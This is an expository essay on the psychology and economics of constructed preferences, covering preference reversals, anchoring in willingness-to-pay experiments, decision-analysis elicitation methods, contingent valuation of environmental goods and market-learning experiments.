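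David Schkade and Eric Johnson applied the method to preference reversals in 1989. Besides the difference in looking times, they found that people chose between bets differently from how they priced them. Choosing took much less time, and people often compared the two bets directly. When they priced a bet or rated its attractiveness, they considered one bet at a time. They often began with a value based more on the payoff when pricing, or more on the probability when rating, and then adjusted it. People whose starting values followed this pattern more closely reversed their preferences more often.

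That is a correlation, and the causation might run the other way, perhaps because people who care about payoffs both look at them and start from them. Schkade and Johnson's third experiment is better evidence, because they manipulated the starting point and reversals between prices and ratings became significantly less common. If people had been retrieving a stored value for each bet, they would have had little reason to search for information so differently when pricing and when choosing. A defender of stored values could still reply that the reversals arise afterwards, when people translate the value into dollars.

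### An identification number and the price of a keyboard

Preference reversals make constructed values look disorderly, because the same person contradicts herself. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec set out to show that constructed values can also look orderly.

Their first experiment took place in a market research class at the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They showed 55 students six products, including wine and a keyboard, without mentioning prices. The average retail price was about $70. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, an American identification number unrelated to the products. She then stated the most she would pay for each. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, and a random offer of the kind Lichtenstein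 and Slovic had used in 1971 gave students a reason to state their true maximum.

The table gives the average maximum price for four of the products, with the students sorted into fifths by the size of their number.

| Fifth of students | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest numbers | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
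| Third | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest numbers | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

For all six products, students with the highest numbers offered 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as those with the lowest. Yet in every row, students offered more for the keyboard than the trackball and more for the rare wine than the average one, and over 95% of individual students ranked the products in each pair this way. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of an arbitrary level and orderly differences "coherent arbitrariness."

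They explain it by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact price. A student might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her number is 25, her range doesn't settle whether she should buy the average wine for $25, and something incidental leads her to say yes. She then has to stay consistent with that answer, so the rare wine must be worth more than $25 too, and the maximum prices she states have to fit both answers.

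However, the students might have been guessing at shop prices rather than stating preferences. The next experiments therefore used annoying noises, which have no market price, and everyone heard a sample first. In one, 132 people at MIT were split into three groups. The researchers asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen to a 30-second high-pitched scream again for 10 cents, asked another the same question about 50 cents, and asked the third neither question. Participants then stated, nine times, the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Every group asked for more to hear longer noises (28, 49 and 66 cents on average for the three lengths), and the ratios between a person's prices did not differ among the groups. The groups'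 prices did not converge over the nine rounds.

In a version with longer noises and stakes ten times higher, students' first answers set the scale for their later ones. Some of the 90 students began with a 100-second noise and asked $3.78 to listen to it. Others began with a noise six times as long and asked $5.16, not much more. By the third round, each group had reached the length the other started with. Those who had worked up to the long noise asked $7.15 for it, and those who had worked down to the short one asked $2.01. Length affected the price much more once students had an earlier price to compare it with.

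Ariely and colleagues tested whether participants had treated the suggested sums as information about how bad the noise was. In their test, 44 students heard three different but equally unpleasant noises and considered sums of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three sums, so if students were treating them as information, the order should not have affected how much they asked for. But students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, so the first sum still had more influence than the latest one.

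Markets did not remove the influence of the starting figure either. In auctions among groups of six to eight students, bids converged within each group but not between groups with different starting figures. The average payment per noise was 59 cents after a starting figure of $1 and 8 cents after a starting figure of 10 cents. Other market experiments had eliminated preference reversals by penalizing inconsistency. These participants were consistent, and nobody can run a money pump on a person merely because all her prices are too high or too low by the same proportion.

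### Why orderly prices do not reveal a stored utility function

Suppose an economist fits a function to one participant's prices without knowing about the suggested sum. He would find, roughly, that

price for t seconds = k × g(t),

where g rises with the length of the noise. The prices go up when the noise gets longer, they contain no cycles, and they predict what she will ask next time. He might well conclude that he had measured how much she dislikes the noise. But the experimenter influenced k by tossing in a number at the start. The economist has learned something about g, and k is what he needs if he wants to know whether 50 cents is fair compensation.

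Ariely and colleagues recall a related point from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that even consumers who picked at random among the baskets they could afford would buy less of a good, on average, when its price went up. A downward-sloping demand curve is therefore weak evidence that consumers have underlying preferences. Similarly, a person's choices may be transitive only because she remembers her earlier ones and keeps to them. To find out how much of her utility function came from the first question she was asked, an investigator has to vary that question at random across people, rather than observe one person for longer.

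Some of the results suggest that people brought more to the laboratory than k and g. After pricing the long noises, the 90 students ranked eleven nuisances, including the noise, by how annoying they were. On average the noise came second, between missing a bus by a few seconds and finding that the milk was spoiled. The students' social security numbers affected their prices but had no detectable effect on the noise's rank, though a sample of 90 can't exclude a small one. This fits the idea that the students knew how unpleasant the noise was compared with other unpleasant things but didn't know how many dollars that came to.

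In a final experiment without money, 59 people at Berkeley chose between the noise and drinking a mixture of a sports drink and vinegar. When the researchers first mentioned one minute of noise, people preferred the noise to the drink up to an average of 82 seconds. When they first mentioned three minutes, the limit was 162 seconds. In both groups people would put up with more noise to avoid a larger drink, but the suggested figure changed how much noise they would accept to avoid a given amount of it. Some researchers who later repeated experiments of this kind found much weaker effects, so the sizes reported in 2003 may not be typical.

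### The order in which reasons come to mind

Coherent arbitrariness describes a pattern of answers, and Ariely and colleagues deliberately left open what goes on in the mind when a number influences a price. Weber and Johnson looked to memory for an explanation, and they report evidence that considering a number makes facts that agree with it easier to recall for a short time. For example, someone who has just wondered whether a gamble is worth more than $90 has its attractions in mind when she sets her price.

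Weber and Johnson propose that people generally answer questions about value by asking themselves a series of smaller questions and answering those from memory, often without noticing. A person who has to pick one of three CDs first asks herself what she likes about each. If she has to reject one, she starts with what she dislikes. A homeowner setting a selling price thinks first of the house's good points, while a buyer may start with its defects. The order matters because recalling some things temporarily makes competing things harder to recall. They compare this to almost remembering a new telephone number, hearing a clerk read out the old one, and then being unable to recall the new one at all.

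Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan named this idea query theory and tested it on the endowment effect in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). In this effect, people who have just received a mug (sellers) typically want at least twice as much money to give it up as others (choosers) would accept in place of a mug. The usual explanation is that giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases. The three researchers asked participants to list their thoughts as they decided, and found that sellers and choosers thought of different things in a different order, and that these differences predicted their prices. Changing the order in which people considered the reasons could eliminate the effect or produce a similar gap between people who owned nothing.

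According to query theory, a person asked to value a mug already has memories of mugs, uses for money and earlier purchases, but she may not have combined them into an overall value. One could define her true value as the one she would reach if she considered everything at once, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give each consideration, and query theory has no rule for that.

Weber and Johnson also describe evidence on stability, which the hidden-utility premise assumes and the gamble experiments had hardly addressed. In research by Vicki Morwitz and her collaborators, answering a single question about whether they meant to buy a personal computer made people about a third more likely to have bought one several months later. This shows that a question can change behaviour, but not quite that it can change a ranking, since some people may have already wanted a computer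 and needed only a reminder.

### How much is there before the question

Researchers who say that people construct preferences make claims of very different strength. The most extreme claim is that a person has nothing relevant in mind until someone asks, which is the third umpire's position in Tversky and Thaler's joke. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec come closest to it in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2005), named after Mark Twain's character who gets his friends to pay to paint a fence. In three studies, they found that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even when they have already sampled it. They claim this only for some cases, and no one in this literature defends the extreme view for every option. That view would be hard to reconcile with the students' ranking of the noise between a missed bus and spoiled milk.

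Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who had written about labile values with Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1980, took a more moderate position in *Value Elicitation* (1991). He contrasted two assumptions an investigator might make. One is that people have articulated values, meaning ready answers to any question they are asked. The other is that they have only basic values and must infer what these imply for a particular question, except on familiar matters where they have had a chance to settle their views. With only basic values, the woman looking for a flat would know that she wants low rent, a short commute and plenty of room, but she would not know how many extra minutes on the train she would accept for a second bedroom until she had to decide.

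The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, made a bolder claim. He suggested that people pursue many goals that cannot be measured on a common scale, so they may be able to rank only some of their options against each other, and "there exists nothing to be maximized". He thought this was true of how people should decide as well as how they do. Fischhoff's tenant has to do some work before she can rank the flats, but if Krantz is right, she may never be able to rank them all, however much work she does.

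The mildest claim is that a complete ranking exists and people's answers distort it. Lichtenstein and Slovic still leaned toward this view when they reported their casino experiment. The economist Charles Plott later proposed a more optimistic version, in which people discover preferences they already have. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) mention it in *Constructing Stable Preferences* as an alternative to construction. Someone who holds this view can give up invariance and keep existence, and the practical task is then to identify the distortion.

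Preference reversals are compatible with all of these views. The 2003 experiments support Fischhoff's, because an irrelevant number changed the rates at which people traded unlike things, but not their comparisons along a single scale, such as longer and shorter noises. An observer can therefore rely on part of a person's preference order, such as when one flat is better than another on every attribute. But when one flat is cheaper and the other larger, he may have to ask, and how he asks may help determine the answer.

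### Where the theory applies

By 2006 the idea had spread well beyond the study of gambles. That year Lichtenstein and Slovic edited a large volume, also called *The Construction of Preference*, drawing on psychology, law, marketing, philosophy, environmental policy and economics. In 1995 Slovic had limited the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, for which he thought people have no "master list" to read from.

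The students who bid on wine and chocolates were dealing with ordinary products and small stakes. But they had probably never named the most they would pay for a box of Belgian chocolates, since shops set the price and customers only decide whether to pay it. The question can therefore be unfamiliar even when the product is familiar. A person may have eaten chocolate all her life and know which kind she likes, yet still have no maximum price in mind.

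Hoeffler and Ariely thought that the economists and the constructivists were each right some of the time. An expectant father who has never bought a pushchair doesn't know whether a heavy one is stable or merely heavy, while a mother who has owned a heavy one is certain that she wants a light one. To study how people move from uncertainty to a settled preference, the researchers tested 84 undergraduates using unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and points earned. Some students only read descriptions of 20 noises, and some also heard them. Others made 20 choices between two noises, either with an obvious best option each time or with a real trade-off. Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs.

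Preferences developed and stabilised fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and making repeated choices also increased stability. Experience seems to teach people how much of one thing they would give up for another, which newcomers don't yet know. This supports the economists' view that experienced buyers choose according to a ranking they already hold, but it does not show that different experience would have led them to the same ranking. The students' preferences stabilised as they made decisions the experimenters had designed, and a different set of early trade-offs might have produced different preferences that were equally stable.

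## How decision analysts changed their methods, 1978–1999

A client who answers an analyst's questions is in much the same position as the students who settled their preferences by choosing between unpleasant noises. She may come away with clear trade-offs, but neither she nor the analyst can tell how much those trade-offs depend on the questions. From the late 1970s, some people who designed or studied such questions began to worry about this. Most of the early doubters were behavioural researchers, who studied how people decide rather than advising them. Some analysts continued to assume that clients had a hidden utility function and treated contradictory answers as errors to correct, while others came to see their job as helping clients build values.

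### Guessing what one will want

In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) argued that a rational choice involves two guesses, one about uncertain consequences and one about the chooser's own future preferences. A woman of 25 who is considering becoming a surgeon has to guess both what the work is like and what she will care about at 50. Researchers had spent twenty years revising how the theory of choice treated the first guess, but had only recently started on the second. March, an organisation theorist, had long been sceptical that goals exist before choices. In *The Technology of Foolishness* he listed "the preexistence of purpose" among society's articles of faith.

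March opened his 1978 essay with a student's question: might the practical procedures of decision theory make people's decisions worse? He replied that the case for them rested on theorems, which prove that certain procedures are best if someone specifies the situation and applies the procedures correctly, and on clients' willingness to pay for the service. He had no direct evidence that the procedures improved anyone's choices, and he admitted that his answer may have been less reasonable than the question. The theorems also take the client's preferences as an input, so they can't show that an analysis is sound if the client made up those preferences during the interview.

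Two years later, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, examined the interview itself. They too found an "article of faith", the belief that people have reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questioning can bring out. This belief implies that a good questionnaire is a neutral instrument. But if people don't know what they want, the questions can confuse them, which produces random error, or hint at a correct response, which produces systematic error. The questions can also make people's opinions seem clearer than they are, which makes their answers too extreme. People who act on these answers may go ahead when they should be cautious, or hold back when they should act.

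The three psychologists limited this doubt to complex and unfamiliar issues. For those, they thought there might be no substitute for an interactive interview in which the questioner admits to helping create the values and suggests ways to think about the problem more deeply. They cautioned that even the greatest care might leave fundamental inconsistencies, and that people might sometimes have to accept that they don't know what they want and plan accordingly.

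### One client, several utility functions

Decision analysts had their own reason to worry about inconsistent answers. Their method assumes that expected utility describes people's preferences in simple cases, and uses it to work out what they should do in complicated ones. In *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (1981), Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker examined the simple cases. A standard gamble offers a choice between a sure sum S and a chance p of winning G, with L otherwise. An analyst can fix any three of these quantities and ask the client for the fourth, so there are four ways to build the same function. The analyst also chooses the probabilities and sums, whether to use gains, losses or a mixture, whether the client takes on a risk or gets rid of one, and whether to present the gamble abstractly or as part of a story. In theory, none of these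 choices should affect the shape of the client's utility function.

Fishburn and Kochenberger pooled 30 published utility functions from five studies to find their typical shape. Hershey and his colleagues later sorted the 28 that had a clear curve by the type of question used to elicit them. The table separates outcomes below each person's target (roughly, losses) from those above it (roughly, gains).

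| What the client named | Below target | Above target |
|---|---|---|
| The sure sum, S (17 functions) | 16 risk-seeking, 1 risk-averse | 4 risk-seeking, 13 risk-averse |
| The probability, p (11 functions) | 2 risk-seeking, 9 risk-averse | 8 risk-seeking, 3 risk-averse |

The studies in the first row suggest that people gamble to avoid losses and play safe with gains, while those in the second row suggest the opposite. The studies used different people, so comparing them could not show that the question caused the difference. *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982) reported experiments in which each of the analyst's five decisions affected the results. It concluded that it is difficult to speak of "the" utility function of a given person.

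The word "indeterminacy" in the working paper's title became "bias" in the article's. Calling an answer biased suggests that it misses a correct value, but if the answer is indeterminate, no correct value exists. Both words appear in the article's summary, with no indication of which applies.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, devised a stricter test. They asked the same people for a certainty equivalent and later for the matching probability, or in the reverse order. The two answers should agree even if a person dislikes risk or treats a 0.5 chance as if it were about 0.4, because both questions concern the same pair of options. The test therefore also applies to many rivals of expected utility theory.

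Doctors had the same difficulty when they used utility assessment to find out which treatment a patient wanted. Bursztajn (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, warned that different methods could give inconsistent results and might miss general rules a patient wanted to live by.

### Treating inconsistency as error

An analyst could still keep the premise by treating the inconsistencies as random error. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987) describes an experiment that took this approach. Participants judged policies for controlling air pollution that differed in cost to consumers, pollution-related illness and pollution-related deaths. Their direct judgements were quite reliable over two weeks. Additive utility functions fitted to those judgements were also stable, and very accurately predicted the judgements participants made two weeks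 earlier or later.

When participants in the experiment ranked the outcomes before giving them numbers, an error on one outcome tended to go with a similar error on the next, presumably because people chose each number to fit its neighbours. Many statistical methods assume that errors are independent. Correcting for the correlation made little difference to the predictions, which is reassuring for analysts who use these simpler methods.

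These results are good evidence that people's answers to one kind of question can stay stable for two weeks, though participants may have formed those answers in the first session. Repeating a method also doesn't show what answers another method would have produced.

Some psychologists also thought that inconsistent answers could come from consistent preferences. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) presents a model in which people have underlying preferences for gambles but distort them when expressing them as prices, ratings or choices. In principle, an analyst who knew how each scale distorted the answers could infer the underlying preference. Jonathan Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, likewise treated trade-offs between values, such as money and risk, as things to measure, and looked for ways around the problems in measuring them.

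An analyst has to know an error's form to correct it, and the access part of the premise assumes that he does. In *Bias in Utility Assessments*, Johnson and Schkade (1989) used both certainty equivalents and matching probabilities and found that the size and even the direction of the bias depended on the gamble's probability and on the gap between its outcomes. Giving people an explicit starting figure could also change the bias. An analyst therefore needs a theory of the error for each gamble he uses and can't just subtract a standard amount from every certainty equivalent.

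### Analysts who accepted that they were building

The French operational researcher Bernard Roy had created the ELECTRE methods, which compare options on several criteria without assuming a hidden true utility function. In a 1993 article he contrasted a realist approach, in which the analyst describes preferences the decision maker already has, with a constructivist one, in which analyst and client develop working hypotheses and reason from them to a recommendation. An analyst using ELECTRE checks whether there are strong enough reasons to call one option at least as good as another. If the reasons are not strong enough in either direction, the analyst can leave the two options incomparable instead of forcing a complete ranking.

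The American analyst Philippe Delquié reached a similar position in the same year. According to Slovic, Delquié held that advising people on decisions is basically about constructing preferences where the right choice isn't obvious. He also held that the process must be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness, and that truth lies in the process rather than in the outcome. Yet his paper was about eliciting preferences free of the compatibility and prominence biases, so he still thought that some influences on an answer were distortions. An analyst can call an influence a distortion without believing in a hidden utility function, but must then explain what it distorts.

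Decision analysts did not need new mathematics to abandon the assumption that people have a hidden true utility function. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards's *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986) described how to split a complex value into parts, elicit numbers for each part and combine them. Edwards had introduced fellow psychologists to the economic theory of choice in 1954. Analysts can use these techniques to measure values that people already hold, but a group of behavioural researchers soon proposed using them to create values.

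### What people would pay for nature

Their target was contingent valuation, a survey method that economists had used for about 25 years to value things that nobody sells, such as wetlands or clean air. The surveys describe an imaginary market and ask people what they would pay for some change. They gained legal weight in the United States in 1989, when a federal appeals court interpreted CERCLA, a law on pollution damage. The court gave stated values equal standing with values inferred from behaviour. It also accepted that a place can have value for people who never use it, which surveys can measure but which usually can't be inferred from purchases.

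Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that people don't already have the dollar values such surveys try to measure. They arranged goods by how much experience people have of buying them. Shoppers buy groceries all the time and can attach prices to them fairly easily. Appliances, cars and homes are progressively harder, and for an endangered species the link between value and money may not exist at all. They accepted that people have strong feelings and values about nature, and denied only that people hold these values in dollars before being asked.

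Earlier experiments supported Gregory and his colleagues. Kahneman and Knetsch had found that Toronto residents would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in the lakes of one small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. They thought people were buying moral satisfaction, and that a small good cause provides about as much of it as a large one. Gregory's group suggested instead that people had no well-defined monetary value for the fishing. The endowment effect also appeared in the surveys, where the gaps between buying and selling values were much larger than economic theory predicts.

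In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (1993), Irwin, Slovic and colleagues produced a preference reversal with environmental goods. In one experiment, participants chose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and also put a cash value on each. The researchers expected people to choose the air, because they can give nobler reasons for it, but to put a higher cash value on the computer, because computers have familiar prices. As Slovic reports, 41% of respondents chose the cleaner air but put a higher value on the computer. Some versions of the choice question asked which improvement people would pay more for, which makes it hard to argue that the reversal arose because people treated the choice as an ethical question and the valuation as a financial one.

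In a 1979 study, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a loss to society a death from a given cause was, compared with a standard financial loss of $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. People answered with a multiplier, so 2 meant twice as serious as the standard. If they had dollar values in mind for these deaths, the second group's multipliers should have been 100 times as large as the first's.

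The two groups gave almost the same multipliers. For a death caused by alcohol, the average was 0.91 with the large standard and 0.89 with the small one, which implies a loss of $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. Both groups put deaths from smoking and alcohol at the low end and deaths from pesticides and nuclear accidents at the high end. Gregory and colleagues allow that there may be other explanations. Perhaps people ignored the dollar amounts and used the standard as a convenient "1". But that would also mean that the survey had measured only how people compared the deaths, not what they were worth in money.

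Some evidence supported the surveys. Their results roughly matched market values where a market existed, and were within about 50% of indirect estimates, such as those based on travel costs. Many practitioners concluded that careful surveys could work, while some critics wanted to abandon them. Gregory and his colleagues still wanted monetary values for environmental damage, but thought researchers should build them openly.

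### Archaeologists and architects

They wrote that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there", but as architects building a defensible expression of value. An archaeologist can compare her account with what is in the ground. An architect can't check a design against a building that doesn't exist yet, so Gregory and his colleagues proposed five criteria for judging the process:

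- It should accommodate the many dimensions of value. A forest may matter for its timber, its beauty, its species and its religious meaning, and people asked for one overall figure tend to neglect some of these.
- It should minimise refusals. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents refused to name a sum or said zero, although they expressed strong values on other scales.
- It should exclude irrelevant considerations. People may want more for damage by a hated chemical company than for the same damage by a storm, but under CERCLA the blame does not affect the value.
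- It should separate facts from values, so that people can say how much they care about fish without having to learn toxicology.
- It should ask the right question. When a factory has polluted a lake, the court needs to know how valuable the loss is, and what residents would pay out of their own pockets is a different matter.

The first criterion conflicted with the view of most economists, who trusted the value people gave a good as a whole but not the values they gave its separate parts. Gregory and his colleagues thought the research on decision-making supported the reverse. People simplify more as a problem gets harder, usually without realising it, so an overall judgement of a complicated good probably leaves out the most.

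Their proposed method has four steps. For a spill in Lake Michigan, the analyst would first meet with three to ten groups of affected people, such as environmentalists and local businesses, each with three to seven members. Together they would list everything about the damage that matters, down to measurable items such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach. Second, the groups would score each item from 0 to 100 and give the items weights, which the analyst would check for consistency. For example, someone who says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C. Third, the analyst would add up the weighted scores and convert the total to dollars. Fourth, the analyst would vary the numbers to see which ones affect the result most.

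The conversion to dollars brings back the problem of the 1979 study. In theory, one item with a known price is enough to convert the whole total. Suppose the damage comes to 60 units. If the fishery's losses account for 2 units and cost $1 million, each unit is worth $500,000 and the polluter owes $30 million. If falling house prices account for 5 units and cost $10 million, each unit is worth $2 million and the polluter owes $120 million. Gregory and his colleagues recommend using several such items in practice, which would expose the disagreement but not resolve it.

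They also acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had used their method to value environmental resources, and that it would consult fewer than 100 people where an ordinary survey might reach thousands. They accepted that every method affects the values it elicits and that they could not know exactly how theirs would do so. They defended it by saying that the analyst would record each step, so that others could inspect what went into the answer.

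### Two answers about a habitat

A smaller case shows how the archaeologist and the architect would handle contradictory answers. A council must choose between two plans for a riverbank. Plan A scores 80 out of 100 for habitat and 20 for cost, where a high cost score means a cheap plan. Plan B scores 30 for habitat and 90 for cost. If habitat has weight w and cost has the rest, the totals are

A = 80w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 60w
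B = 30w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 60w.

They are equal when w is 70/120, or about 0.58. The analyst asks the council's representative to make a series of choices, which imply a weight of 0.7. He then asks her to match plans by filling in missing costs, and her answers imply a weight of 0.4.

| Habitat weight | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (from choices) | 62 | 48 | A |
| 0.4 (from matching) | 44 | 66 | B |
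| 0.55 (the average) | 53 | 57 | B |

An analyst who thinks the representative has a true weight may average the weights from the two methods and recommend plan B. This is sensible if both methods scatter evenly around the truth. But the prominence effect gives him reason to expect choices to favour the more important attribute every time, and averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. The recommendation also depends on how far he trusts each method. If the choices count for more than about 61% of the average, the combined weight passes 0.58 and plan A wins. The representative would see a recommendation based on "her" weight of 0.55, a number she never gave, and would not know how close the result was.

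The architect would show her both answers and could explain the disagreement as a trade-off between habitat and cost. Plan A scores 50 points higher than plan B on habitat and 70 points lower on cost, so it is better only if a point of habitat is worth more than 1.4 points of cost. Her choices implied that it was worth about 2.3, and her matching answers implied about 0.7. She might realise that she had thought about rare birds while choosing and about next year's budget while matching, and decide on a weight that takes both into account.

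She might also remain undecided. Knowing this, the analyst could look for a third plan that scores, for example, 60 on habitat and 72 on cost. Its overall score would be 63.6 with a habitat weight of 0.7 and 67.2 with a weight of 0.4, higher than both original plans at either weight. An analyst who had already settled on 0.55 would have had less reason to look for it.

But the analyst also influences her when he returns the conflict to her. She gives her third answer after he has pointed out a contradiction, and probably while he waits for her to remove it. The students who revised their bets in 1971 were in the same situation. His choice of scales can influence her too. If a habitat score of 100 stood for restoring twice as much land, the same number of points would represent more habitat, and the weight should rise. Baron notes that ratings are a useful measure of trade-offs only if irrelevant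 features such as the range don't affect them, so Gregory and his colleagues insist that the analyst specify the range carefully and keep it fixed.

### What makes one construction better than another

If the representative had no habitat weight before the interview, it isn't obvious why 0.6 would be a better result than 0.3. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, responded to this problem by proposing a "building code" for eliciting preferences. They described faults that can arise while people construct a preference and offered guidelines for reducing them, much as a code for houses rules out walls that are likely to fall down without telling the architect what to build.

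They added that the code must suit the purpose, and distinguished design from prediction. A construction that is good for one can be bad for the other. If the council wants to predict a referendum on the riverbank, it needs to know how people will actually vote, including any grudge against the company that polluted it. If it wants to design a plan that people would support after thinking it through, it may need to leave the grudge out.

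Requiring consistency excludes very little. Weights of 0.7 and 0.4 each produce a consistent ranking, as did the prices influenced by the experimenters' arbitrary numbers. The requirement can also exclude reasonable preferences. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that constructing a preference is not irrational as long as people do it reasonably. The usual tests of consistency assume that the context of a choice contains no relevant information, but people often face unfamiliar options and may learn from the context. If the representative gives habitat more weight after seeing that every plan on the council's list protects the riverbank, she may be inferring that the riverbank is unusually valuable.

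Another possible standard is thoroughness. Someone who has considered the birds, the budget and the anglers probably has a better-founded weight than someone who has considered only the birds. But two thorough interviews may still produce different weights. Slovic accepts this, at least for medicine, where he thinks quite different justifications for a treatment could be equally legitimate if the patient has worked them out thoughtfully. That may be good enough for a patient choosing for herself, but it is harder to accept in a damages case, where a company may owe $30 million or $120 million depending on which of two careful procedures the court prefers.

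This freedom also lets the analyst steer the client's preferences. Slovic describes a 1991 paper on informed consent in which the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised this problem. Doctors had begun to give patients the main responsibility for decisions, partly to respect their autonomy and partly to avoid being accused of imposing a treatment. MacLean argued that this reasoning fails if the patient's preference takes shape while the doctor explains the options, because the doctor is then helping to construct it. He thought the doctor should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. He had no simple rules for this, beyond making the conversation more involved than usual.

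The same skills can be used by people who don't share the client's interests. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic observe that people look for cues about what they want in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Advertisers and politicians want to know what shapes preferences as much as counsellors do. The three psychologists propose that people learn to understand these influences themselves, which is a lot to expect of a client who hired an analyst because the problem was too complicated for her.

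The record-keeping that Gregory and his colleagues recommend makes steering easier to detect, but it can't show how the client would have answered questions nobody asked. Their final step can't show this either, because it only varies the numbers people have already given. To measure the procedure's influence, an analyst would have to vary the procedure itself, for instance by asking comparable groups to consider the attributes in different orders. If the groups arrived at similar weights, order would have had little influence. Part of the method also pushes groups toward agreement. When they disagree about the total damage, the analyst may ask each group whether it would accept small changes that bring the totals closer together. This may be good mediation, but the resulting agreement is poor evidence that the groups valued the lake alike.

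March's student might suggest judging an analysis by its results, such as whether clients are glad of their decisions five years later. That would catch some bad advice, but a client's satisfaction depends on what she wants by then, which the analysis may have influenced. For example, she may be pleased with plan A because she has learned to think of a riverbank mainly as habitat.

The constructive approach is easiest to defend when people already care about something. Gregory and his colleagues assumed that residents valued beauty, fish and jobs before the analyst arrived, much as Fischhoff (1991) allowed that people have basic values. A construction is worse if it omits something the client cares about or depends on something she would call irrelevant. By that standard, an analyst can object to a survey that leads people to forget the fish, but he can't choose between habitat weights of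 0.7 and 0.4 if the representative had the same considerations in mind when she gave each, because her basic values did not include a rate of exchange. He can show her that the decision depends on that rate and let her set it, or he can set it himself and say that he did.

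## The case for stable preferences underneath, 1990 to today

An analyst who asks a client to choose a rate for trading one good against another assumes that she doesn't already have one. Many economists thought the experiments didn't justify this assumption. Most participants were students answering unfamiliar questions for the first time, and a person can know how much she likes a gamble and still price it badly.

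Charles Plott, who with Grether had once tried to eliminate preference reversals, developed this reply in 1996 as the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the hypothesis is that people begin with limited awareness of their surroundings and of the consequences of their acts, then learn what they prefer through practice, feedback and sobering experiences. If Plott is right, existence holds for everyone, and invariance holds for anyone with enough experience.

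### Learning to be consistent

In a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, described in Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003), each participant saw a pair of bets, said which was better and named a fair price for each. If the answers conflicted, the experimenter put the participant through one cycle of a money pump, for real money, and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers agreed. Of 83 participants, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they needed 1.7 cycles on average to stop. Only five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third.

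Participants never played any of the bets, so they learned nothing about what it is like to own one. To pass, they only had to put the higher price on whichever bet they had picked, which they could have done even if they had picked by tossing a coin.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people sell bets in a second-price auction, where the person with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest asking price. Reversals appeared in the first round. After five rounds, asking prices generally agreed with choices, and the usual reversal (choosing the P bet but pricing the $ bet higher) was no more common than the opposite one. People who priced the bets individually had similar results at first but had not reached the same agreement by the fifth round.

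This result could also arise if people were copying the market price rather than discovering their preferences. Suppose five owners ask £3, £4, £5, £6 and £7 for a $ bet, so the market price is £4. If everyone moves halfway towards £4 in the next round, the average falls from £5 to £4.50. Prices for the P bet start closer together and have less room to fall, so the $ bet gets cheaper relative to the P bet. Reversals then decline without anyone learning what they like.

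Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that asking prices in Cox and Grether's auctions followed earlier market prices. They also describe Knetsch, Tang and Thaler's experiment with coffee mugs. Buying and selling prices moved towards each other over the rounds in second-price auctions among ten people, but moved apart when the ninth price set the market price. If repetition uncovered the true value of a mug, the pricing rule should not have mattered.

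To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues set the market price at the median bid, which copying raises about as often as it lowers. Their 175 students traded in groups of five or seven. The $ bet offered a 0.19 chance of £18, and the P bet a 0.81 chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end the students chose between the bets.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus buying price, $ bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
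| Average selling price minus buying price, P bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Usual and opposite reversals, selling prices | 49 and 10 | 42 and 19 |
| Usual and opposite reversals, buying prices | 39 and 10 | 41 and 12 |

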